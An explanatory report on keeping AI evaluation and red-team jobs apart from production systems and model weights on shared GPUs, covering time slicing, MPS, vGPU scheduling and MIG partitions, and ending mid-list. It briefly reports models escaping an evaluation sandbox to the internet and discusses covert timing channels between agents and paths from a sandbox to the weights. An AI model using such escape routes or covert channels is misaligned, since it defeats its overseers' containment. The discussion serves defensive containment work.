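# Keeping AI evaluation and red-team workloads apart from production systems and model weights on shared accelerators

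## What evaluations share with production systems and model weights

Workload isolation on shared accelerators means keeping an AI developer's jobs from disturbing one another when they run on the same pool of chips. An accelerator is a chip that does large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and Google's TPU is another. Training uses these chips to produce a model's weights, the very long list of learned numbers that makes up the model. Production inference uses the weights to answer customers' requests. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In a red-team run, people or other models try to make a model or system fail.

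Evaluations and red-team runs are particularly hard to isolate. Many let the model write and execute code, and developers often turn off safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI, for example, runs a cybersecurity evaluation without the classifiers (filtering models) that block high-risk hacking activity in its products. OpenAI's chips also handle customer traffic and hold the model weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

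### Why developers share the chips

The main reason is cost. GPUs are expensive to buy and to run, so operators look for ways to keep them busy, as Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars*, note at the start of their study of leaks between tenants. (A tenant is a workload or user that shares hardware with others who should not be able to affect it.)

Customer traffic comes in bursts, so an operator that has promised fast answers must hold enough GPUs for the peak, and many of them sit idle for most of the day. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent runs on 8,054 production GPUs to fill the gaps in customer traffic with batch jobs that can wait, and reports that this saves 2,170 GPUs. At Ant Group, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, replayed a week of traffic from 1,100 GPUs that served seldom-used models and found that the owners could have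 lent out about 38% of the GPU time. They call this an idealized upper bound. It also depends on owners being able to resume work quickly. If an owner needs four minutes to reload its model, the share of GPU time it can lend falls below 8%.

Most evaluations can wait, so they seem well suited to running on borrowed GPUs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one cluster of 2,416 GPUs, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the GPU time, while pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0%. The laboratory reserved most GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest, so evaluations waited longest in the queue. They also used their GPUs inefficiently. A run of HumanEval, a programming test, spent 29.5% of its time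 loading the model and preparing data and another 19.0% checking the programs the model had written. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports the same contrast on a newer cluster, where jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median GPU utilization of 98.4% and small jobs left their GPUs mostly underused.

Sharing can recover only so much, though. The Shanghai team saw a median GPU utilization of 99% in that cluster and concluded that putting two jobs on one GPU may not suit language-model development. The laboratory also served its models from a separate cluster. "Shared accelerators" can mean that two workloads use one chip at the same moment, take turns on it, or use different chips in a cluster with common storage and networks. Capacity can also move between departments. The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025) reports a video of December 17, 2025, in which OpenAI's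 president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet demand for a new image generator. His statement is evidence that OpenAI reassigned capacity, but not that it ran two workloads on one chip.

### The inference server and the sandbox

The simplest evaluations put questions to a model and score the answers. An agent evaluation gives the model a task and tools, and it runs in a loop:

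1. An evaluation program sends the task to the inference server, the program that holds the weights in accelerator memory and answers requests to the model.
2. The model's reply contains a command, such as a line of code to run.
3. The evaluation program passes the command to a sandbox, a restricted computer environment, which executes it.
4. The output goes back to the inference server as new input, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time.

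The weights stay on the server throughout. The sandbox usually needs only ordinary processors.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in (*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). An example configuration in the institute's *Sandboxing* documentation gives the sandbox one processor core, half a gigabyte of memory and no network access, which it doesn't need because Inspect carries the messages. If the agent's own control program runs inside the sandbox, it needs one outward connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that when outside organizations run cyber evaluations on its models, the environment should by default connect only to the model's API (the interface programs use to send it requests), and the API keys should stay outside.

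The separation is less clean in practice because the evaluation program sits between the server and the sandbox, with network access and often its own keys. According to Inspect's documentation, a tool's code runs in this program, except for work it explicitly sends to the sandbox. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access. The institute also expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

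Because of this split, a model that breaks out of its sandbox would still need to reach its own weights. It has access to the machine underneath and whatever networks and passwords that machine can use, but it would need a path from there to an inference server or to the storage that holds the weight files. How long and how well guarded that path is depends on what the two sides share.

Evaluations may share a good deal with production systems. One inference server can process evaluation and customer requests at the same time, using a single copy of the weights. Anthropic writes that its training and evaluation workloads "have typically run in sandboxes isolated from our production systems". This describes where commands run, but not whether the inference servers that the sandboxes call use the same accelerators as customer traffic.

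Some evaluations run untrusted code on an accelerator. A test of AI research ability may give the model a GPU to train or improve a smaller model. A GPU-programming test has to run the model's programs on the kind of chip they target. In a fine-tuning attack, testers train a model further to see whether this removes its safeguards. If they use the developer's own service, they supply only data and the developer's code does the training, but any training code they write themselves runs next to the weights. When an evaluation runs untrusted code on a GPU, the GPU is inside the sandbox, and any weakness in how GPUs are shared affects the evaluation's security.

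A few evaluations give testers the model weights, for instance so that they can inspect the model's internal activity or fine-tune it freely. A boundary between server and sandbox then no longer protects the weights. Their security depends on the testers' machines and the terms of the agreement, unless the developer keeps the weights on its own hardware and lets the testers work there.

### What tenants can share, from the chip outward

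The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. A container is a packaged group of processes that shares the host's kernel with other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

| Shared resource | What it is | Which workloads share it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | The parts of the chip that do the arithmetic; NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 132 | Workloads on one GPU |
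| Cache | Small, fast memory between the compute units and the main GPU memory | Workloads on one GPU |
| GPU memory | Room for weights and working data; 80 GB on a common H100 | Workloads on one GPU, together or in turn |
| Link to the host | The connection between a GPU and the machine's ordinary processors | Workloads on one GPU, and sometimes several GPUs |
| GPU-to-GPU links | Fast connections, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, that let GPUs work as a group | Workloads on connected GPUs |
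| Driver | The software that passes work from programs to the GPU | Containers on one machine |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system | Containers on one machine |
| Storage | Files of weights, saved training states, data and results | Often a whole cluster |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems | Every workload that holds a copy |
| Network services | Package stores, web caches and similar servers | Every workload that can reach them |

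Giving each tenant its own GPU addresses only the top of this table. Red Hat, which sells software for such clusters, points out that GPUs assigned to different tenants can still exchange data over their direct links unless the operator divides those links too. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where, must respect the same divisions. Red Hat also claims that most production failures in shared GPU environments come from mismatched layers rather than hardware limits. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because each layer has its own settings and often its own administrators.

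Workloads can share the resources at the bottom of the table without running on the same chip. Before July 2026, OpenAI's research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own container. Many of these runs used one shared credential to fetch software packages from the same internal Artifactory server. OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated from one another in most settings, but two agents on different machines could both write to that server.

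### Four ways isolation fails

Interference means that one workload slows another or changes its results. The effect on customers can be small. Liu and colleagues report that on Tencent's shared GPUs, the wait for the first piece of an answer grew by less than 5%. Evaluations can suffer more, because a sandbox that is slow or short of resources alters the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks at six levels of sandbox resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest limits. Part of the difference came from crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, a different coding benchmark, five times the memory added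 only 1.54 points.

Anthropic varied the resource limits on purpose in these runs, without interference from other jobs. But shared clusters use such limits to protect jobs from each other, so here the isolation itself changed the measurement. In a test for a dangerous capability, limits that are too tight could make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because customer traffic slowed the inference servers, though it did not measure the effect. A developer can avoid the problem by dedicating hardware to evaluations, but outside evaluators mostly cannot.

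Leakage occurs when information about one workload reaches another. A program may read data that an earlier user left in GPU memory, or it may infer information through a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing. Gu and colleagues placed two programs in separate hardware partitions of one H100. By measuring small delays in its own memory reads, one program could identify the language model the other was running and estimate the length of the prompts and answers. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to communicate through the same kind of signal. The sender alternates between activity and rest, and the receiver reads the pattern as ones and zeros. Side channels threaten the privacy of a developer's customers, and covert channels could let two agents communicate during a test that assumes they cannot.

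Corruption is an unwanted change to another workload's data, and it can happen without an attacker. When Tencent's system takes memory back from a batch job in the middle of a calculation, the job can produce wrong text. To prevent this, the system reports which memory it took, and the job discards and recomputes the affected work. Shared storage carries a more serious risk. If a sandbox can write to a folder on its host, an agent could rewrite a configuration file in that folder and give later evaluations more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect blocks such folders unless the evaluator explicitly allows them. Write access to stored weights or training data would be even worse, because the damage would spread to every system that uses the model.

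Escape means that a workload acts outside the environment that should contain it. It may break through the sandbox to the host, or it may use a network connection that somebody left open. Network traffic that leaves an environment is called egress, and much of containment is deciding which egress to permit. Inspect's automatic configuration switches the network off, but a custom configuration replaces the automatic one, and Docker, the container software underneath, allows outbound internet access by default. If an evaluator's custom configuration omits the one line that disables the network, the sandbox can reach the internet.

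Deliberate escape is also a concern after OpenAI's models got out of an evaluation environment in July 2026 and reached the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of a container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out still faces a second boundary. On its clusters, Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic by default and has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

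### Where the boundary of a large model runs

The size of a model largely decides which of these boundaries matter for its weights. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one of the learned numbers) and store each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 TB = 1,000 GB

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per GPU = 12.5, so at least 13 GPUs

The actual number is higher because the server also needs memory for the conversations in progress. GPUs commonly come eight to a machine, so the practical minimum is two machines, which have 16 GPUs and 1,280 GB in total. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 2 TB, or 25 GPUs. With newer 141 GB chips, the one-byte version fits on a single eight-GPU machine with 128 GB to spare.

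Shi and colleagues at Ant Group spread a 373 GB model over eight 141 GB GPUs, about 47 GB on each. They lend GPUs only as complete groups, with one model active on a group at a time, partly because large models fill the group anyway. When the model that owns a group is idle, its weights move to the host's ordinary memory so that it can restart in seconds. Copies of a model's weights can therefore be in GPU memory, host memory and storage, and anyone protecting the weights has to protect all three.

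A large model therefore has to be isolated at the level of whole machines and clusters. That isolation depends on who can log in to those machines, which networks reach them, which credentials open the storage, and what remains in memory when a group of GPUs is reassigned. Methods of dividing one GPU, such as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, which partitions a chip in hardware, matter for small models and test jobs, since even a whole 80 GB chip can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each. In the Shanghai clusters, users requested a single GPU for most jobs, although those jobs together used less than 2% of the GPU time.

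## Time slicing, MPS and capped shares of one GPU

Operators have two software methods for running several workloads on one GPU: time slicing, where the workloads take turns on the whole chip, and NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets them run at the same time. Operators can also cap how much of the GPU each workload may use.

### How programs take turns

NVIDIA GPUs use time slicing by default. A program that wants to use the GPU first creates a context, which holds its memory addresses and the other resources it needs. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), describe how the GPU switches between contexts:

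1. Each program puts its tasks, such as calculations and memory copies, in a queue.
2. The driver groups each program's tasks and adds the groups to a list for the GPU.
3. A scheduler in the GPU picks one group and runs its tasks. Only one context can be active at a time, so this program has all the compute units.
4. When the tasks finish or the turn runs out, the scheduler moves on to the next group.

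NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how long a turn lasts. Kim and colleagues measured a limit of about 2 ms on each of three GPU models. A program that finishes its work sooner gives up the rest of its turn.

The programs' data stay in GPU memory between turns, so all of it has to fit at once. Gilman and Walls (2021) found signs that even the small, fast memories inside the compute units keep their contents, possibly because moving the data would slow the switch.

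Each context has its own memory addresses, so a program can't normally read or overwrite another's data. But time slicing doesn't reserve memory for each tenant, so one program can use so much that another's next memory request fails. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is no memory or fault isolation between tenants, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and computing power. An ordinary program error usually ends only the program that made it, but a fault that forces the operator to reset the GPU ends every tenant's work.

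### How MPS runs programs together

A small program may occupy only a few of a GPU's compute units. Under time slicing, the others stay idle until its turn ends. MPS lets another program use them. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains the sequence:

1. A control program starts an MPS server on the machine.
2. Each tenant's program connects to this server when it starts to use the GPU.
3. The program then sends its work straight to the GPU. The server manages only the few resources that the programs still have in common.
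4. The GPU runs tasks from several programs at once, sometimes on the same compute unit.

NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* describes MPS as a service for cooperating programs. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one user account at a time, and other users wait until that user's programs have finished. An operator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA advises checking first that isolation between the users can safely be ignored.

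A sample listing in NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Interface* shows a training program and an evaluation program on one GPU under the same server. Sharing a GPU this way may be unsafe even when both jobs belong to the same developer. If they run under one user account, an evaluation that executes model-written code may have the training job's file permissions, unless containers or other controls separate them.

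Since the Volta generation of 2017, each MPS program has had its own memory addresses. On earlier GPUs, a stray write could change another program's data without causing an error, according to an older edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*.

A fatal GPU fault in one program still affects every MPS program on that GPU, according to the current edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. The error report doesn't identify the program that caused the fault, and all the affected programs have to exit before the server accepts new work on that GPU.

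A fault in one program can also spread to other GPUs. Suppose program A uses GPU 0, program B uses GPUs 0 and 1, and program C uses GPU 1. A fault in A stops B, and because B also uses GPU 1, the fault stops C too, even though A and C share no GPU.

Killing a program while its work is still running on the GPU may cause other programs sharing that GPU to hang, fail or produce corrupted results. Evaluation software often kills test code that exceeds a time limit. Under MPS, it should first use the control program to end that code's GPU work, which NVIDIA says is safe for the other programs.

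### Caps under MPS

MPS can limit each program to a percentage of the GPU's threads, the parallel strands of work that a GPU runs. A 25% limit stops a program from using more than a quarter of them, but doesn't reserve that quarter. Other programs can run on the same compute units and slow the first program down.

NVIDIA suggests limits that add up to more than the whole GPU. For *n* programs, it prefers a limit of 100% ÷ 0.5*n* each over 100% ÷ *n*, because busy programs can then use capacity that idle ones leave unused. With four programs, each gets a limit of 50%, for a total of 200%.

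If a program fails to connect to MPS, it runs without it and outside its caps. NVIDIA recommends a setting that allows only one process to open the GPU. The MPS server is then that process, so every other program has to go through it.

On GPUs from the Ampere generation (2020) or later, an operator who wants firmer limits can assign each program a fixed group of compute units. MPS then blocks any program without a group from starting and does not assign more units than the GPU has. The programs still compete for the cache and memory outside the compute units. Bakita and Anderson, who built the partitioning tool nvtaskset, report that it enforces partitions more strongly than MPS and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

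MPS also has a memory cap, and a request beyond it fails with an out-of-memory error. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* introduces a newer version of the cap with a soft and a hard limit. The newer cap counts all of a program's GPU memory, which the older one did not, and works with the Linux kernel's resource controls.

### Shares of time for virtual machines

A vGPU is a share of a physical GPU that looks to a virtual machine like a GPU of its own. Unless the operator also divides the chip in hardware, vGPUs take turns. NVIDIA's *vGPU Features* describes three schedulers:

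- **Best effort**, the default, skips idle vGPUs and gives their time to busy ones. It guarantees nobody a minimum.
- **Equal share** divides the time equally among the running vGPUs. If one has no work, its time goes unused.
- **Fixed share** gives each vGPU a set fraction that depends on its type, even when other virtual machines are switched off.

Suppose a GPU has four equal slots of 2 ms each:

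4 slots × 2 ms = 8 ms per cycle

Under fixed share, each of four tenants runs for 2 ms and then waits 6 ms for its next turn. A tenant gets 2 ÷ 8 = 25% of the GPU even when the other three are idle, so a job that needs 100 ms of GPU time takes about 400 ms.

Under best effort, the same job takes about 100 ms beside three idle neighbours and about 400 ms beside three busy ones. The operator wastes less of the GPU, but the tenant can't predict how fast the job will run. Equal share matches fixed share while all four vGPUs are running. If two of them shut down, each of the remaining two gets half the GPU.

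Real turns are close to those in the example. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* gives a default of 480 turns per second for fewer than eight vGPUs, or 2.083 ms each. Operators can set turns between 1 and 30 ms. Longer turns waste less time on switching, which suits training and large batches of evaluations, but they lengthen each tenant's wait. With four tenants and 30 ms turns, each would wait 90 ms between turns.

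If a vGPU's turn overruns slightly, the equal-share and fixed-share schedulers add the extra time to a running total and shorten its later turns to compensate. In a sample log from NVIDIA, the scheduler aimed for turns of about 2.00 ms, and the actual turns were within 0.01 ms of the intended 2.083 ms. This enforcement covers only the GPU's graphics and compute engine, and the other engines support only best-effort scheduling.

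### Quotas and priorities in a cluster

Many clusters use Kubernetes, which places containers on machines. A quota limits how many GPUs a team's jobs may request in total, and Kubernetes rejects any request that would exceed it. Priorities determine which job goes first when GPUs run short.

If an urgent job doesn't fit, Kubernetes can preempt less important ones. It gives them 30 seconds by default to shut down, then assigns their GPUs to the urgent job. A preempted evaluation loses whatever it hasn't saved and must reload its model when it restarts.

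These rules control who gets a GPU, but not how heavily a job uses it. To run several jobs on one GPU, Kubernetes relies on methods such as time slicing and MPS. According to Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, MPS isolates containers only through its thread and memory caps and gives no hard guarantee of speed. As of July 2026, MPS sharing was still an early feature that operators had to switch on. In another option, described in Kubernetes' *GPU allocation*, jobs share a GPU by amount of memory or by a fixed number of shares. On an undivided GPU, this gives no hardware isolation either.

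| Cap | Can a tenant exceed it? | What the cap leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MPS thread percentage | Not while it runs under MPS | Other programs may use the same compute units |
| MPS groups of compute units | No | Competition for cache and memory |
| MPS memory cap | Requests beyond it fail, but the older version misses some memory | Competition for cache and compute units |
| Best-effort vGPU | There is no cap to exceed | Speed depends on the neighbours |
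| Equal-share or fixed-share vGPU | Briefly; later turns are shorter | The chip's other engines |
| Kubernetes quota | No | How heavily a job uses its GPUs |
| Kubernetes priority | Yes, if teams can choose their own | A team can mark its tests as urgent and push out production jobs |

### How much neighbours slow each other

Kim and colleagues timed a small program on an RTX 3080, first alone and then beside a program that multiplied matrices, the main operation in AI models. A 2.0 ms task took about the same time in both cases because it fitted into one time slice. A 2.5 ms task took about 4.5 ms when the GPU was shared, because the GPU switched to the other program before the task finished. Every further 2 ms of work added another delay of about 2 ms. These figures exclude any wait for the first time slice, so a user might notice a longer delay.

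Operators of customer services also track tail latency, because an average can hide the worst delays. They often use the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. In the four-slot example, suppose each request needs 1 ms of GPU time and requests arrive at random, rarely enough that they don't queue behind each other. A request that arrives early in its tenant's turn finishes in 1 ms. One that arrives too late to finish in that turn waits for the other three tenants and takes 7 ms. The average is 4 ms, and the 99th percentile is 7 ms. On a dedicated GPU, every request would take 1 ms.

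NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* compares ways of sharing a GPU between speech-recognition and speech-synthesis models. Each GPU handled about 0.76 requests per second with time slicing and about 1.00 with hardware partitions, so throughput was roughly a quarter lower with time slicing. NVIDIA sells the partitioning feature, so it has an interest in this result, and throughput is a poor guide to how long the slowest requests take. A loss from time slicing is plausible, though, because switching takes time and small models leave much of the GPU idle during their turns. Better scheduling can keep the harm to customers small, as it does on Tencent's shared GPUs.

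### How interference changes a test score

Some evaluations measure speed directly. A GPU-programming test, for instance, may score a model on how fast its program runs. Suppose one model's program takes 2.0 ms on an idle GPU and another's takes 2.5 ms, which is 25% slower. If only the second ran beside the busy neighbour in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it would take about 4.5 ms and appear 125% slower than the first. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the neighbour would cause much the same delay each time. The tester needs to time both programs on a GPU that nobody else is using.

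Time limits create a similar problem for agents. Suppose each step of a task takes 30 seconds on the inference server and 30 seconds in the sandbox. In one hour, the agent can take 60 steps. If another workload doubles the server's response time, each step takes 90 seconds and the agent gets only 40. It may then fail tasks it could have solved, and the test would underestimate the model.

Caps on the sandbox can also distort a score, as they did in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs. Kubernetes lets an operator guarantee a container some memory and set a higher limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic first set both to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end a task. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the benchmark's recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell by about two-thirds, while the change in the score stayed within the noise.

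Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both values for each task. It also suggests being skeptical of differences between models of less than 3 percentage points unless the test setups are documented and match. Evaluators should therefore report any such cap with the score.

### What the turns reveal to a neighbour

Time slicing also leaks information. Kim and colleagues showed that a program without special permissions can learn what another program on the same GPU is doing from the length of that program's turns. They tested three consumer graphics cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. The spying program measured how long the GPU paused it, and a classifier compared the pattern of pauses with recordings the researchers had made in advance.

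In one experiment, the neighbour was training one of 20 known image-recognition models, and the classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications into one number.) The score was still 94.0% when the neighbour trained on images that weren't in the recordings. In another experiment, the neighbour was a Chrome browser that opened one of 200 websites, and the classifier's first guess was right 92.1% of the time.

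The method worked less well when other programs shared the GPU. With one to three extra programs running on the RTX 4090, the F1 score averaged 85.9% when the number of extra programs matched the recordings and 67.7% when it didn't. The lowest score was 50.2%, while random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues call the first experiment "model recovery", but the classifier only picked a design from a list, and the researchers needed recordings of every candidate beforehand. The method could reveal which design a developer is training, but it didn't obtain any weights. The researchers expect it to work on machines with several GPUs and on other makers' chips, but they didn't test either of these, or data-center GPUs.

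Two cooperating agents could also use the length of their turns as a covert channel. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, but it needs no more access than their attack did.

MPS removed the turn-taking delays between two computing programs, but it doesn't handle graphics. The browser therefore still took turns with the spying program, and the website attack was 93.6% accurate with MPS switched on.

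Existing defences against GPU side channels mostly divide the cache or restrict access to the chip's performance counters. They have little effect here because the attack uses neither. Kim and colleagues propose several others, without testing them:

- **Restrict the timer.** The operator could block the timing function that the attack uses or make it less precise, but an attacker might find another clock.
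- **Change the turn limit.** The attack depends on knowing the longest possible turn, so it would lose accuracy if the limit changed.
- **Make all turns equal.** Their length would then carry no information, but a tenant with little work would leave part of its turn unused.
- **Separate the schedulers.** Hardware partitions keep a tenant in one partition from seeing the turns in another.

Equal turns would close only this leak. In a paper for a February 2026 security conference, Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated leaks between virtual machines that took turns on one GPU through vGPUs. Their attacks used small caches that store recent address lookups. One tenant's work changes what is in these caches, and because a rule about turn length doesn't undo the change, another tenant can detect it during its own turn.

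Caps are useful for performance. Fixed turns keep a test job from taking a customer-facing service's share of GPU time, and memory caps keep it from using up the memory. But caps don't provide a security boundary, because a program that stays within its limits can still crash other programs sharing the GPU through MPS or leak information about their work. Caps are a reasonable choice for jobs that don't need protection from each other, such as two batches of ordinary questions to small models. An evaluation that runs model-written code on a GPU needs stronger isolation, such as a GPU of its own.

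## NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU: dividing one chip in hardware

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one NVIDIA GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units, cache and memory. Programs in different partitions run at the same time, as they do under MPS, but they don't compete for cache or memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020. The second generation arrived with the H100 in 2022. According to Gu and colleagues, it added hardware features for confidential computing, which is meant to keep even the host's operator from reading a workload's data. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists chips up to the Blackwell generation's GB200, and its product page also lists the newer Rubin generation. Some smaller chips allow only two or four partitions.

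The maximum number of MIG partitions per GPU has stayed at seven while GPU memory has grown. The smallest partition had 5 GB on the first A100 and has 34 GB on the GB300, according to NVIDIA's preliminary specifications. At one byte per parameter, a 25-billion-parameter model would fit in that 34 GB partition, so a single partition can now hold production models that once needed most of a GPU.

### What each partition receives

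A program's request for data passes through several parts of the chip:

1. A compute unit sends the request through a port on the crossbar, the switch that connects the compute units to the memory system.
2. The request reaches a slice of the L2 cache, the large cache that all compute units share on an undivided GPU. If the data is there, the cache returns it.
3. If not, a memory controller fetches the data from GPU memory over a memory channel.

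According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG, each part of this path belongs to one partition. Each partition also has its own copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory.

This arrangement makes performance steadier. On an undivided GPU, a program that reads a lot of data pushes other programs' data out of the cache and keeps the memory channels busy. Under MIG, it can fill only its own cache slices and saturate only its own channels, so programs in other instances should keep the same cache and memory bandwidth.

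Unlike MPS, MIG also isolates faults. NVIDIA promises that a failure in one partition won't affect applications in the others. If an evaluation crashes while running model-written code, a production model in another partition should keep working.

An operator can divide a partition further into what NVIDIA calls compute instances. NVIDIA's *Concepts* explains that these have their own compute units but share the partition's memory and engines. Programs in two compute instances can also exchange data through a communication feature that NVIDIA doesn't support between partitions. An untrusted evaluation and a production model therefore need separate partitions. MPS also works inside a partition, but programs that use it there have only MPS's weaker protection from each other.

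### Partition sizes on an H100

MIG treats the chip as eight memory slices and seven compute slices, and operators choose from a fixed list of combinations called profiles. The profile 3g.40gb, for example, has three compute slices and 40 GB of memory. The table covers the H100 with 80 GB and 132 compute units. The sizes come from NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, and the compute-unit counts come from a driver listing in lasy's *nvidia-smi*.

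| Profile | Memory slices (of 8) | Compute slices (of 7) | Compute units (of 132) | Share of L2 cache | Copy engines | Most that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1/8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1g.20gb | 2 | 1 | 26 | 1/8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 | 2 | 32 | 2/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 4 | 3 | 60 | 4/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 | 4 | 64 | 4/8 | 4 | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | 8 | 7 | 132 | all | 8 | 1 |

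Suppose a developer wants to run three jobs on this GPU:

- a production model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each, or 30 GB of weights
- two evaluation jobs, each testing a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 16 GB of weights

The production model needs a 40 GB partition and each evaluation needs a 20 GB one. The operator might want to give the production model the larger 4g.40gb profile and each evaluation a 2g.20gb, but these don't fit:

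4 + 2 + 2 = 8 compute slices, and the chip has 7

With 3g.40gb for the production model, they do:

3 + 2 + 2 = 7 compute slices

4 + 2 + 2 = 8 memory slices

60 + 32 + 32 = 124 compute units, so 8 of the 132 (6%) are unused

All the memory slices are in use. Dividing the chip reduces the usable memory the driver reports by about half a gibibyte, from 79.25 GiB to 78.74 GiB. The weights take up 62 GB, and the rest of the memory holds working data such as conversations in progress.

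Partitioning wastes more of the chip when a job is idle, because the other jobs can't use its partition. If no customers are using the production model, its 60 compute units and the 8 unassigned ones sit idle, which is just over half of the chip. An evaluation limited by arithmetic speed would also take roughly four times as long on 32 compute units as on all 132.

The position of each partition in memory also matters. A 3g.40gb partition can start at memory slice 0 or 4, and a 2g.20gb partition at slice 0, 2 or 4. If the production model occupies the second half of the memory, both evaluations fit in the first half. If it occupies the first half, only one 2g.20gb partition fits in the second. The other evaluation could use a 1g.20gb partition at slice 6, which has fewer compute units and less cache, or wait for another GPU.

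### Capacity that fixed sizes waste

Other layouts leave more of the chip unused. Seven 1g.10gb partitions use 112 compute units and leave 20 (15%) idle. They also leave one 10 GB memory slice unusable, because no compute slice remains for it. Denneman (2026), in *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity*, calls this stranded capacity.

Denneman tested placement on a server with eight H100s. He started seven virtual machines with 4g.40gb partitions, and each went to a different GPU. Each of those GPUs still had half its memory free but only three compute slices, which was enough for a 3g.40gb partition but not for another 4g.40gb one.

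The order in which jobs start also matters, because MIG never moves an existing partition to make room. When Denneman started virtual machines with 3g.40gb partitions, the software placed the first partition in the second half of the GPU's memory, leaving the first half free for a 4g.40gb partition. He reports that older Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, sometimes handle this less well.

An operator can avoid some failed placements by offering fewer partition sizes. If every user gets a 3g.40gb partition, placement is predictable, but one compute slice stays unused even when the GPU is full. Denneman suggests that operators who don't need hardware isolation use time-sliced vGPUs of mixed sizes, which don't leave compute capacity unused in this way. For an evaluation that runs untrusted GPU code, stronger isolation may justify some wasted capacity.

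Profile names are only a rough guide to speed. The cloud provider Scaleway's *How to use the NVIDIA MIG technology on GPU Instances* (2023), since updated to cover newer chips, includes a driver listing for the B300. It shows 70 compute units for both the two-slice and three-slice profiles, but 62 for the four-slice profile. Up to three two-slice partitions fit on the chip, and at 70 units each they would need 210, but the chip has only 148. The listed figure therefore can't be what each partition gets when the chip is full. Evaluators who compare results across partitions should record how many compute units each run actually had.

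### Changing the layout

An operator can create and delete partitions without restarting the machine, but only when the partitions are idle. NVIDIA suggests using seven partitions for customer requests during the day and one large partition for training at night. All seven jobs would have to stop before the switch, so a long agent evaluation would need to finish or save its progress first.

On an A100, the operator has to reset the GPU to turn MIG on, and the setting survives a reboot. GPUs from the H100's generation onward don't need the reset but lose the setting when the driver unloads (NVIDIA, 2025). The partitions disappear at a reboot on both kinds of chip, so an H100 restarts as one undivided GPU unless a startup service restores the layout. If a scheduler then placed two tenants on it, time slicing might be the only thing separating them, so the operator should check the layout before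 admitting any job.

Creating or deleting partitions requires administrator rights by default, but NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* describes how an operator can grant this permission to ordinary users. An evaluation that runs model-written code shouldn't have this permission, because the code could then change the partitions that isolate it.

### Restrictions on communication between GPUs

NVIDIA's 2025 guide ruled out all direct transfers between GPUs under MIG. The current guide allows direct transfers between partitions on the same GPU, but still not between partitions on different GPUs. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data among GPUs, doesn't work with MIG.

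MIG is therefore unsuitable for a model that must exchange data between several GPUs, such as the trillion-parameter example that needed at least 13. Here it is mainly useful for small production models and evaluations that need only part of a GPU.

The missing links help security by giving a program in one partition fewer routes to other chips. But partitions can still use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a device such as a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Cutting an evaluation off from the network therefore requires separate controls on the network card.

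### What all the partitions still share

MIG divides the compute units and the memory system, but some parts of the GPU and its host remain common to every partition:

- **The host link.** All partitions use the same one, usually a PCIe connection. Gu and colleagues note that MIG doesn't guarantee protection for this link. If an evaluation is loading a large model, a production job in another partition may have to wait for its own transfers.
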